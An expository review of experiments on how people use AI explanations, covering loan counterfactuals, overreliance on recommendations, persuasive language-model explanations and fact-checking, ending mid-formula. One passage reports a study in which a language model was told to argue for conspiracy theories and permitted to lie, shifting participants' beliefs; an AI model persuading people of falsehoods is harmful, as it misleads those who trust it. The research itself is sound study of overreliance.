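Most counterfactuals give a single point, such as an income of £36,000 with a debt of £12,000. An applicant whose salary rises to £38,000 then has to guess whether he would still be approved. He would not have to guess if he were given the range that leads to approval, which for our bank is any income of at least £36,000 combined with any debt of at most £12,000.

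*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, compared single-point counterfactuals with ranges in an online experiment with 252 people who imagined applying for loans. The ranges came from FACET, a method that guarantees that the model approves every application inside them. Participants saw the explanations as a table, as a sentence or as marks on a number line. Twelve questions then tested whether they could pick the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on an altered application, and identify which variable of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal.

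People shown ranges answered 9.2 of the 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people shown points. After removing the effects of format, the choice between ranges and points accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, a very large effect for a study of this kind. Ranges also raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 13.5 to 18.3 out of 25. People shown ranges chose "very likely" over "somewhat likely" for 2.2 of the four predictions, compared with 1.3 for people shown points.

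Part of this gap arises because a range contains more information than a point. People given a range can often answer a question by checking whether the new application falls inside it. People given a point can't do this, and 45 of the 125 people in those groups described judging applications by how close they were to the point. This method is unreliable because an application close to the point can still be refused. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the extra information in a range, but not that ranges are easier to understand when they carry the same information as points. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the people given points learned anything.

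Format mattered much less. People gave about the same number of correct answers with tables, sentences and number lines, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that format had no effect on that number. But people took an average of 6.0 minutes with number lines and 8.2 with sentences. Ranges lost their advantage in confidence when they were shown as number lines, but the study doesn't establish why.

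In this study, people who felt they understood more tended to score higher. Confidence and self-rated understanding together accounted for about 24% of the variation in scores. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that higher ratings don't always mean more learning, because the calculation pooled everyone and didn't include explanation type. Ranges raised confidence, self-rated understanding and scores, so the three would be correlated even if people given the same kind of explanation couldn't tell how well they were doing.

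In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues point out that many experiments on interactive explanations can't separate the benefit of control from the benefit of seeing more. They therefore let all 64 participants generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked, using a modified version of DiCE. One group used fixed settings. For a second group, the software changed the settings at random each time. A third group had sliders to make a variable more or less likely to change, or to exclude it. The variables were called A to F so that nobody could rely on what they already knew.

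| Measure | Fixed | Random | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (out of about 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

People with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, found the work harder and more frustrating, and learned no more. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly. People with fixed settings rated their understanding highest, although they scored the same as everyone else. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as an illusion of explanatory depth. The sliders could equally have made people underestimate what they knew, since the scores don't show which group judged itself correctly.

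With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The participants were technical students, nearly half of them in computer science, and they had half an hour to study a simple artificial dataset. If they found the sliders tiring, a bank's customers probably would too, but customers might not learn as much from the fixed version as the students did.

### What people prefer and what algorithms optimise

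The search methods described earlier look for counterfactuals that are close to the person's data, change few variables, are plausible, or differ from one another. Researchers chose these criteria mostly by intuition, according to Warren and colleagues, and the few user studies support some better than others.

Some evidence supports showing people diverse counterfactuals. In a loan experiment that VanNostrand and colleagues describe, people who saw several counterfactuals did better on a test of understanding than people who saw one, and they also said they understood more. There is less support for changing as few variables as possible. According to Warren and colleagues, people in another study who rated counterfactuals for concreteness, relevance and coherence seemed to prefer ones with three or four changes, whereas the weighted search in the loan example usually changes one. These ratings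 don't show that people learn more from longer counterfactuals, which also give them more to remember.

People can recognise plausible counterfactuals. Participants in one study judged counterfactuals from a generative model to be more realistic and typical than ones with randomly drawn values. But in an earlier experiment by Kuhl's group, also with the alien game, players learned faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. Plausibility may matter less in this game because players have no sense of what is normal for imaginary aliens and nobody has to carry out the change in real life. A loan applicant would have to carry it out, so the result is a weak reason for a bank to stop requiring plausible counterfactuals.

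The criteria omit two things that appear to matter to people. Warren and colleagues knew of no algorithm that favours variables with a few categories over continuous ones, although people made better predictions with the former. Some of the loan participants also wrote that they wanted the explanation to justify the decision, which a counterfactual doesn't do. An applicant can learn from it that £36,000 would have been enough, but not why the missing £6,000 should matter to the bank.

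### Reading a fact about the model as a fact about the world

People who supply their own justification may get it wrong. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) argue that counterfactuals can lead people to mistake a model's associations for causes. In everyday talk, people use counterfactuals to express causes. "If she had taken the other painkiller, she would have won the race" implies that the painkiller she took slowed her down. Most machine-learning models, though, only learn associations in data. A model may predict a high salary for someone who rents a penthouse because well-paid people can afford one. The statement "if Tom had rented a penthouse, the system would have predicted a higher salary" is true of the model, but a listener may conclude that renting a penthouse would help Tom earn more.

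Tešić and Hahn tested this with 93 people who had to advise a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom to predict that he earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual for each fact, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had had a plant in his office. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each fact predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it. Tešić and Hahn treat a strong recommendation as a sign that the person believes the fact affects salary.

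People who read the counterfactuals recommended action significantly more strongly than either of the other groups, though the overall effect was small. They did not rate the facts as significantly better predictors than the second group did, so a stronger belief in the system's predictions doesn't seem to explain the result. Their recommendations were stronger for things like office plants, smart watches and expensive haircuts, but not significantly stronger for an advanced degree or a change of sector, which people already thought would help.

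A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the result and tested a correction. Half the participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor linked to higher salaries may not cause them, and that the explanations describe those correlations. Among people who saw counterfactuals, those who read the note recommended action less strongly, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The note made no significant difference to the other groups. It therefore seems to have corrected the misreading without making everyone more cautious. However, warning people against a conclusion just before asking them about it may also reveal which answer the researchers expect.

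It is unclear whether counterfactuals are especially misleading, because no group saw another kind of explanation, such as a feature attribution. Perhaps any statement that office plants raise the predicted salary would have had the same effect. The group without counterfactuals was also told that it didn't know how important each fact was, while the counterfactuals showed the direction of a fact's effect on the prediction. Participants also had nothing to lose by recommending an office plant to a friend who was assumed to have the money.

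How much the misreading matters depends on what the person wants to change. Tom wants a higher salary, but the system only predicts salaries, so changing its prediction would not raise his pay. The loan applicant wants a different decision, which the bank's model makes. If he pays off £8,000 of debt and nothing else changes, he gets the loan. He would make the mistake Tešić and Hahn describe only if he concluded that he was now more likely to be able to repay it. A patient who reads that a lower insulin level would have reduced her predicted risk of diabetes is in Tom's position, because she wants to avoid the disease and not just the prediction.

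The same habit of thought may also explain why counterfactuals helped in the alcohol experiment. Warren and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals prompt people to reason about causes. Here the causal reading was correct, because drinking less does lower blood alcohol, so participants could learn about the app and about alcohol at once. Whether a causal reading is correct for a bank's or a hospital's model depends on what the model has learned, and a reader can't tell that from the counterfactual.

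### Choices for a letter to an applicant

A bank that can compute a guaranteed range should probably send one. In the loan example, the letter could read: "We would have approved this loan with an income of at least £36,000 and a debt of no more than £12,000." This also makes clear that the income is enough only while the debt stays within its limit, which an applicant given a single figure could miss. The applicant could still misread the range as a complete rule. The bank would also approve someone who earned £40,000 and owed £16,000, so the letter should add that other combinations may qualify. A second range based on lower debt would show the applicant one of them, and would fit the evidence that people learn more from several counterfactuals than from one.

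Tables, sentences and number lines taught people about equally well, so the bank can use whichever is most convenient. Hoping that customers will understand more is not a good enough reason to add sliders. When a model predicts something people care about for its own sake, such as a disease, a note about correlation is easy to add and some evidence supports it. The bank should also test its letter by asking customers to predict a few decisions, because they could report more satisfaction with a letter that teaches them less.

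The experiments don't settle whether a single counterfactual is much better for a loan applicant than a bare refusal. The clearest test of counterfactuals against no explanation on a realistic subject found a gain of two correct answers out of 40, after people had read dozens of examples. An applicant reads one letter about one decision, but has a reason to study it that paid volunteers lack, and knows more about their own finances than any participant knew about an invented case. None of these studies followed real applicants to see whether they changed the right thing and got the loan.

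## Using explanations to catch wrong recommendations

A loan officer may understand a model well and still not know whether its recommendation on a particular application is right. Researchers therefore measure what reviewers decide as well as what they learn.

### How the experiments are scored

In a typical experiment, people work through cases whose right answers the researchers already know. Everyone sees an AI's recommendation, and some people also see an explanation. Suppose, as an invented example, that each case has two possible answers and the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases.

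| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 64 (80%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 10 = 74 | 68 + 6 = 74 |

People with explanations followed 82 recommendations, and people without them followed 74. Four of the eight extra recommendations were right and four were wrong, so reliance rose but accuracy did not.

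More generally, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people follow a share *r* of its right recommendations and a share *w* of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

An explanation that raises *r* by Δ*r* and *w* by Δ*w* improves accuracy only if *a*·Δ*r* is larger than (1 − *a*)·Δ*w*. When the AI is right 80% of the time, one extra percentage point of *r* makes up for four extra points of *w*.

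Accuracy can therefore improve while people catch fewer errors. If explanations had raised the two rates to 90% and 75%, people would have made 77 correct decisions but rejected only 5 wrong recommendations instead of 10. Someone reading a study that reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped.

Someone who accepted every recommendation would make 80 correct decisions, more than either group in the table. A reviewer improves on the AI only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. In the example, people without explanations reject 10 wrong and 16 right, and people with explanations reject 6 wrong and 12 right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes whether relying on the AI led to a correct decision from whether it was a sensible strategy. If the AI is right more often than the reviewer and she can't tell which cases it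 gets wrong, accepting its recommendation is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

### Counterfactuals, attributions and contrasts

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported a pattern like the one in the table. Explanations made people accept more of an AI's incorrect recommendations and did not improve how well the person and AI performed together. Buçinca and colleagues cite this study among those that weakened early optimism about AI decision support.

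Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested counterfactuals on a harder judgement. They asked 559 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each of 30 real US defendants was to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and a second also saw a model's risk score. Four more groups saw the score with an explanation. Two of these groups each saw three counterfactuals generated by DiCE. For one group, the counterfactuals could change any of the model's six variables ("diverse"), and for the other they could change only age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge ("selective"). The last two groups saw feature attributions from SHAP. One saw the full ranked list, and the other saw just the strongest variable in each direction.

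| Shown with the profile | Prediction score | Gap to the model closed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |
| Full attribution | 0.76 | 54% |
| Strongest variables only | 0.75 | 47% |

The prediction score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, where a new crime counts as 1 and no new crime as 0. The model scored 0.80. The last column shows how far each group moved from unaided people's performance towards the model's. No explanation significantly improved on showing the risk score alone. The scores were also low, since a person who answered 5 out of 10 for every defendant would have scored 0.75.

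On cases the model got wrong, which matter most to a reviewer, people who saw the diverse counterfactuals made significantly better predictions than people who saw only the risk score. No other explanation had this effect. They were also the only group whose opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. The improvement in predictions is encouraging, but it is one significant result among many comparisons. The group's overall score was no higher, so it probably did worse on cases the model got right, by roughly enough to cancel the gain. This pattern would also appear if the counterfactuals had simply made people rely less on the model.

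Participants' comments suggest how a counterfactual might help. One person noticed that the model would have rated a defendant lower risk if he had had more juvenile misdemeanour charges, a fault the score alone could not have revealed. Another lowered the rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have changed its output. But others started ignoring the counterfactuals because they involved huge numbers of convictions or very different ages. One complained that they told him how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why it decided as it did.

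A suspicious explanation can come with a correct recommendation. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of information relevant to the task. The participants suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

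Lee and Chew (2023) compared counterfactuals with explanations that highlight important features. Seven therapists and ten lay people used an AI that was sometimes wrong to assess how well stroke survivors moved. Everyone relied too much on the wrong outputs, but counterfactuals reduced this overreliance by 21% compared with highlighted features. With either kind of explanation, wrong outputs hurt the therapists' performance less than the lay people's. The study had only 17 participants, so the size of these differences is very uncertain.

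The exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations compared the AI's choice with a likely human one, also measured accuracy. People chose from seven exercises, and the AI was right 71.4% of the time. Those who worked without AI chose correctly about 31% of the time. Every group with AI help scored between 54% and 58%, so the recommendations helped a great deal but the type of explanation made little difference. Each of these groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

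The design made the AI's errors hard to catch. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that lay people were most likely to choose by mistake. The alternative in the contrastive explanation was also wrong, so a person who switched to it would still have made an error. With more than two options, a reviewer has to find the right answer as well as spot the wrong one.

### Explanations that people barely read

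All of this assumes that people read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, also assumed this until they looked at their data. Their 283 participants each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again, so the researchers could count how often they changed their minds. Some participants saw no explanation, while the others saw how important each variable was, shown as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

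In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to pick the incorrect option. Of the participants who were given this case and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. Across all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation 44.8% of the time. The 87% figure may overstate how often people ignored explanations, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. Participants were also making some effort, since their share of correct answers rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, though accepting every suggestion would have given about 73%.

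People spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them. A reviewer who reads explanations only when she is surprised will miss mistakes that she and the model both make, which nobody else in the process is in a position to catch.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell the difference only to some extent. Text explanations and bar charts both made switching much more likely than no explanation did, while highlighting had no significant effect. Text seems to have persuaded people with no experience with AI almost equally whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

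These comparisons are exploratory. Spillner and colleagues also tested the text and the charts in a later round than the other two versions and with a different AI, which may account for some of the difference. The results are still a reason to look closely at prose, since the text contained the same information as the other formats.

### Explanations written as prose

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o made a prediction for each case and was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the dataset and prompt. Participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely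 persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only when it was complete, so skipping it saved no time.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. This increase was weaker with somewhat persuasive explanations and tapered off with the extreme ones, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would keep rising with persuasiveness and that accuracy would fall, but neither happened.

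An unplanned further analysis divided the cases by whether the AI was right. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This is close to the pattern in the worked example, though accuracy could still improve slightly here under the formula. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a five-point rise in both rates would add two points to accuracy, and 80 people per condition might not be enough to detect that.

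About 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% did when they also saw a neutral explanation. With the two persuasive styles of explanation, the shares were 22.5% and 23.8%. These differences were not statistically significant, so they are at most a hint that persuasive text makes good reviewers worse.

People making professional judgements have more relevant knowledge. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied 228 evaluators who screened 48 entries to an innovation challenge run from MIT. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw a written rationale. Evaluators screened better with either kind of AI help than without it. Those who saw rationales followed the recommendations more often but screened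 no better than those who saw only the recommendations. They seemed to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria.

A later version of the study introduced the term "productive override" for a person correctly rejecting a wrong recommendation. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone, reports that written rationales suppressed such overrides, mainly when the model recommended rejecting an entry. Evaluators then advanced fewer weak entries but turned down substantially more of the entries that a panel of four experts thought worth advancing. According to the summary, only recommendations without rationales brought evaluators closer to the panel's judgments, a less favourable result for rationales than in the earlier version.

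The summary also reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% among people who worked alone. If that is right, the rationales changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. Measuring only total reliance would not have shown this, just as accuracy does not show the lost errors in the worked example. A funder who fears missing a good idea would see the change as harmful, while a bank screening for fraud might welcome reviewers who reject more readily. The benchmark is also limited, because a "wrong" recommendation here is one that four experts disagreed with, and no one yet knows which entries would have succeeded.

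Expertise may affect what people gain from natural-language explanations. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses beyond the AI's prediction alone, but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Marusich and colleagues found no such improvement in their lay participants. A physician who knows when she is unsure can ask for another test, but a score based on her first answer would not reflect this.

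### Two accounts of when explanations help

According to Fok and Weld, an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets the reviewer verify the AI's answer. Even a faithful description of the model's reasoning is not enough. Suppose an AI recommends an exit from a maze and draws the route. Anyone can check whether the route crosses a wall. A statement that the AI gave most weight to the left-hand corridors could be true, but it wouldn't help the reviewer check whether the exit is right.

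The same difference appears in a loan file. A loan officer who reads "The payslip and the tax return show different incomes" can compare the two documents. "Income counted most against this applicant" describes the model, so she would still have to judge for herself whether he will repay. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation people get.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes and a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions.

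A simple calculation shows how the weighing could work. Let *a* again be the AI's accuracy, *V* the value of a correct decision and *q* the chance that checking a wrong recommendation leads the reviewer to the right answer. If checking never makes her reject a right recommendation, it is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*)·*q*·*V* > cost of checking

Suppose a correct decision earns her £1, a check always succeeds (*q* = 1), and she values her time at £12 an hour, or a third of a penny per second. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check gains her 20p on average, which is worth up to 60 seconds of her time. An explanation that cuts the check from 90 seconds to 30 would therefore lead her to check. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the gain is 5p, which is worth only 15 seconds, so she would do better to accept the recommendation than to spend 30 seconds checking it. On this account, people check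 better models less, and explanations have to become quicker to use as models improve if people are to keep checking.

The two accounts are compatible, because an explanation that doesn't help anyone verify the answer leaves *q* near zero, and then checking isn't worthwhile however little effort it takes. They suggest different remedies, though. If checking takes too much effort, a bank could shorten its explanations or pay loan officers to catch errors. If loan officers can't verify the answer, neither remedy would help.

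### The accounts against the results

The results were disappointing mostly because people couldn't use the explanations to verify the AI's answers. They couldn't yet know whether a defendant would commit a crime or a student would drop out, and the explanations in those studies only rearranged or restated facts already visible in the profile. The same is true of the predictions about grades and income. Spending more time with an explanation doesn't help if nothing in it distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, people had to wait for the text whether or not they read it, so reading it took little extra time, yet they did not become more accurate. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people spent four times as long on their second choice with text as with no explanation, but those without AI experience still followed wrong suggestions nearly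 as often as right ones.

In Lee and Chew's clinical task, a therapist can watch the patient move and compare what she sees with the AI's assessment, and the therapists resisted wrong outputs better than the lay people did. Whether an explanation lets someone check an output therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an early working paper on the innovation challenge, reports a similar pattern. Evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's output on objective criteria overrode it more often, especially when they had a written rationale. Readers can check a rationale against an objective criterion. But the researchers did not assign people to engage deeply, so those who did may have been more sceptical from the start.

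The diverse counterfactuals in the recidivism study are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. No one could use them to verify what a defendant would do, yet people who saw them did better on the cases the model got wrong. The counterfactuals may have exposed unreasonable dependencies in the model, such as a lower predicted risk for defendants with more juvenile charges. That would let people check the model's reasoning instead of its answer, which Fok and Weld give little credit. The result would need to be replicated before it counted for much against their account.

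The theory that people check AI advice when the benefit seems worth the effort explains who reads explanations better than it explains whether reading them improves decisions. It fits Spillner and colleagues' study, where participants hurried when the AI agreed with them, which is when they would expect to gain least from checking. It fits Buçinca and colleagues' results less well. Their participants engaged with the contrastive explanations enough to get better at choosing exercises by themselves, but still did not make more accurate decisions with the AI's help.

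Evidence is mixed on whether financial incentives reduce overreliance on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher stakes reduced it in mazes, but Alex Chan of Harvard Business School found nearly the opposite in a lending experiment. According to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), his participants acted as loan officers on real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why the AI considered one applicant riskier than another, and they skipped explanations more often when their bonus depended on repayment.

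A defender of the cost account can reply that discomfort is also a cost. The explanation might have revealed the influence of race or gender, which would not have raised anyone's bonus and could have made a profitable recommendation uncomfortable to follow. That is plausible, but if any reluctance to look can count as a cost, the account no longer rules out much. Either way, officers whom a bank pays by results may avoid the information that would reveal discrimination.

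The most worrying result is that prose explanations led people to follow wrong recommendations more often. Neither account predicts this. If an explanation can't help people verify an answer, or takes too much effort, they should ignore it and decide as they would with the recommendation alone. Instead, they seem to have treated a fluent explanation as evidence that the recommendation was right. Any account of when explanations help therefore also needs to cover persuasion, which can do harm even when people don't check the answer.

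### Deciding first and seeing both sides

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance in earlier work, but that people disliked it. In the exercise study, people who chose first and then saw a contrastive explanation were not significantly more accurate than people who saw one from the start, and they felt less competent and less in control. Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch. Overall, participants kept a wrong answer about half the time when the AI had offered the right one.

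Another option is to give the reviewer reasons against the recommendation as well as for it. Okoone reports that the researchers behind the innovation study propose testing this. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts after seeing evidence both for and against a claim. The same approach could be used for loan decisions with little effort. The loan officer would see one paragraph arguing for refusal and another for approval, each pointing to the documents in the file that she would need to open.

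## Checking answers written by language models

A loan officer who disagrees with a recommendation to refuse a loan knows that the alternative is to approve it, because those are her only two options. If she instead asks a language model to read an applicant's file and write a page on whether he can afford the loan, and she distrusts the page, she has to work out which sentence is wrong and what should replace it. If the page makes 20 claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, there is only about a 54% chance that all of them are right.

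She may also have less information about the subject than the model, for instance if the applicant's income comes from a family trust abroad. The model wrote both the answer and the reasons for it, and even reasons that accurately described how it reached the answer would not show whether the answer is right.

Language models can also argue persuasively for something false. In the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and substantially lowered belief when it argued against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the models that promoted the conspiracy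 as more informative. But arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments. This is a harsher test than most reviewers face, because an ordinary wrong answer comes from a model that nobody has told to persuade.

In open-ended work, people may never make a clear decision to accept an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a GPT-4 chatbot's answers. The 77 participants used the chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People whose finished work contained more of the errors tended to skip the task details at the start and copy whole passages. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the error. People who avoided the errors were more likely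 to edit what they had pasted. These are correlations, so they don't show that making people edit more would help them catch errors.

### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Fact-checking is convenient for studying reviewers who don't know the answer, because the researchers know it. It also reduces a free-form answer to a verdict of true or false, which is probably easier for the reviewer than checking a full page.

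Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia, to fool readers. The crowdworkers were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, both the passages and the explained verdict, or two ChatGPT arguments, one for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

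Explanations looked like a success overall. People who read them judged 74% of claims correctly, against 73% with the passages and 59% with neither, and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of the 2.5 needed for the passages. The results look different when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| People saw | Correct judgments when the verdict was right | Correct judgments when the verdict was wrong |
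|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the verdict was wrong, people who read the explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Those who caught an error most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation labeled as false a claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that confirmed the claim.

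Showing arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the model's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. With a model that is right 78% of the time, overall accuracy loses about 11 points from the right verdicts and gains about 5 from the wrong ones. If the rates stayed the same, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only for a model that is right less than 60% of the time. A bank might still accept lower overall accuracy if missing an error costs it far more than doubting a correct answer.

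ChatGPT could support the wrong side well enough to mislead people. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. In its argument against the claim, ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth, but in its argument for the claim, it repeated that he was third. People in this group had no passages to consult. In about 42% of their comments, they said they had chosen whichever side seemed more convincing, and in another 27%, both arguments had ended up supporting the same answer.

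### Showing the evidence

Links to sources give readers something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta's responses came from tools based on GPT-4o, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last two columns below come from applying the accuracy formula in the previous section to the rates of agreement.

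| Response contained | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | People's accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if Theta is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Sources alone are better for someone who mainly wants to catch errors. But if people agreed at the same rates with an assistant that is right 80% of the time, sources and an explanation together would lead to the largest number of correct decisions.

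In the first row, people agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often matched what people already believed. The researchers also checked that all the sources were real and relevant, which a chatbot's sources might not be. People clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that offered any. Many may have treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, which would not protect them from invented sources.

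Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers found the contradictions in the material and did not assign them at random, so the three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

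Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people fact-checking AI outputs were more accurate with the help of an AI assistant. Showing them the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict led to overreliance, whereas showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw a language model's verdict on each of eight claims, along with its certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the evidence with one click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. The uncertainty explanations came from CLUE, the method from Sun's thesis that identifies where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict. For each claim, participants chose either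 to use the model's verdict or to do more research.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not significant. This is disappointing because the researchers had expected uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance. Some readers also found these explanations contradictory and confusing. The certainty percentage may have been enough, because people used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

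People given explanations opened less of the evidence but didn't follow significantly more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had access, so the experiment can't show that access prevented overreliance. People could also avoid a wrong verdict by asking for more research, without having to identify the error.

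In the experiment by Si and colleagues, adding passages to the explanation did not significantly help people when the verdict was wrong. The ten passages totaled nearly 1,900 words, whereas Warren and colleagues gave people two documents that they could open beside the verdict. Both findings could be right if people use evidence only when there is little to read. In the newer study, people who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less, though the correlation was weak. If that holds elsewhere, the reviewers most likely to accept an error also tend to check the evidence least.

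### Measuring whether a justification reveals errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a model's justifications help people check its answers. Error verifiability is the degree to which a justification enables a rater to assess whether the answer is correct. A rater judges each answer without its justification and then with it. Let *G* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *c*₀ be 1 if the rater judges the answer correctly without the justification, and *c*ⱼ be 1 if she judges it correctly with the justification. The measure, called balanced verifiability, is

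*v*_bal = ¼(*v*_FP + *v*_TN + *v*_FN + *v*_TP)

Each term is the average of *c*ⱼ over one group of answers. The last column gives invented figures.

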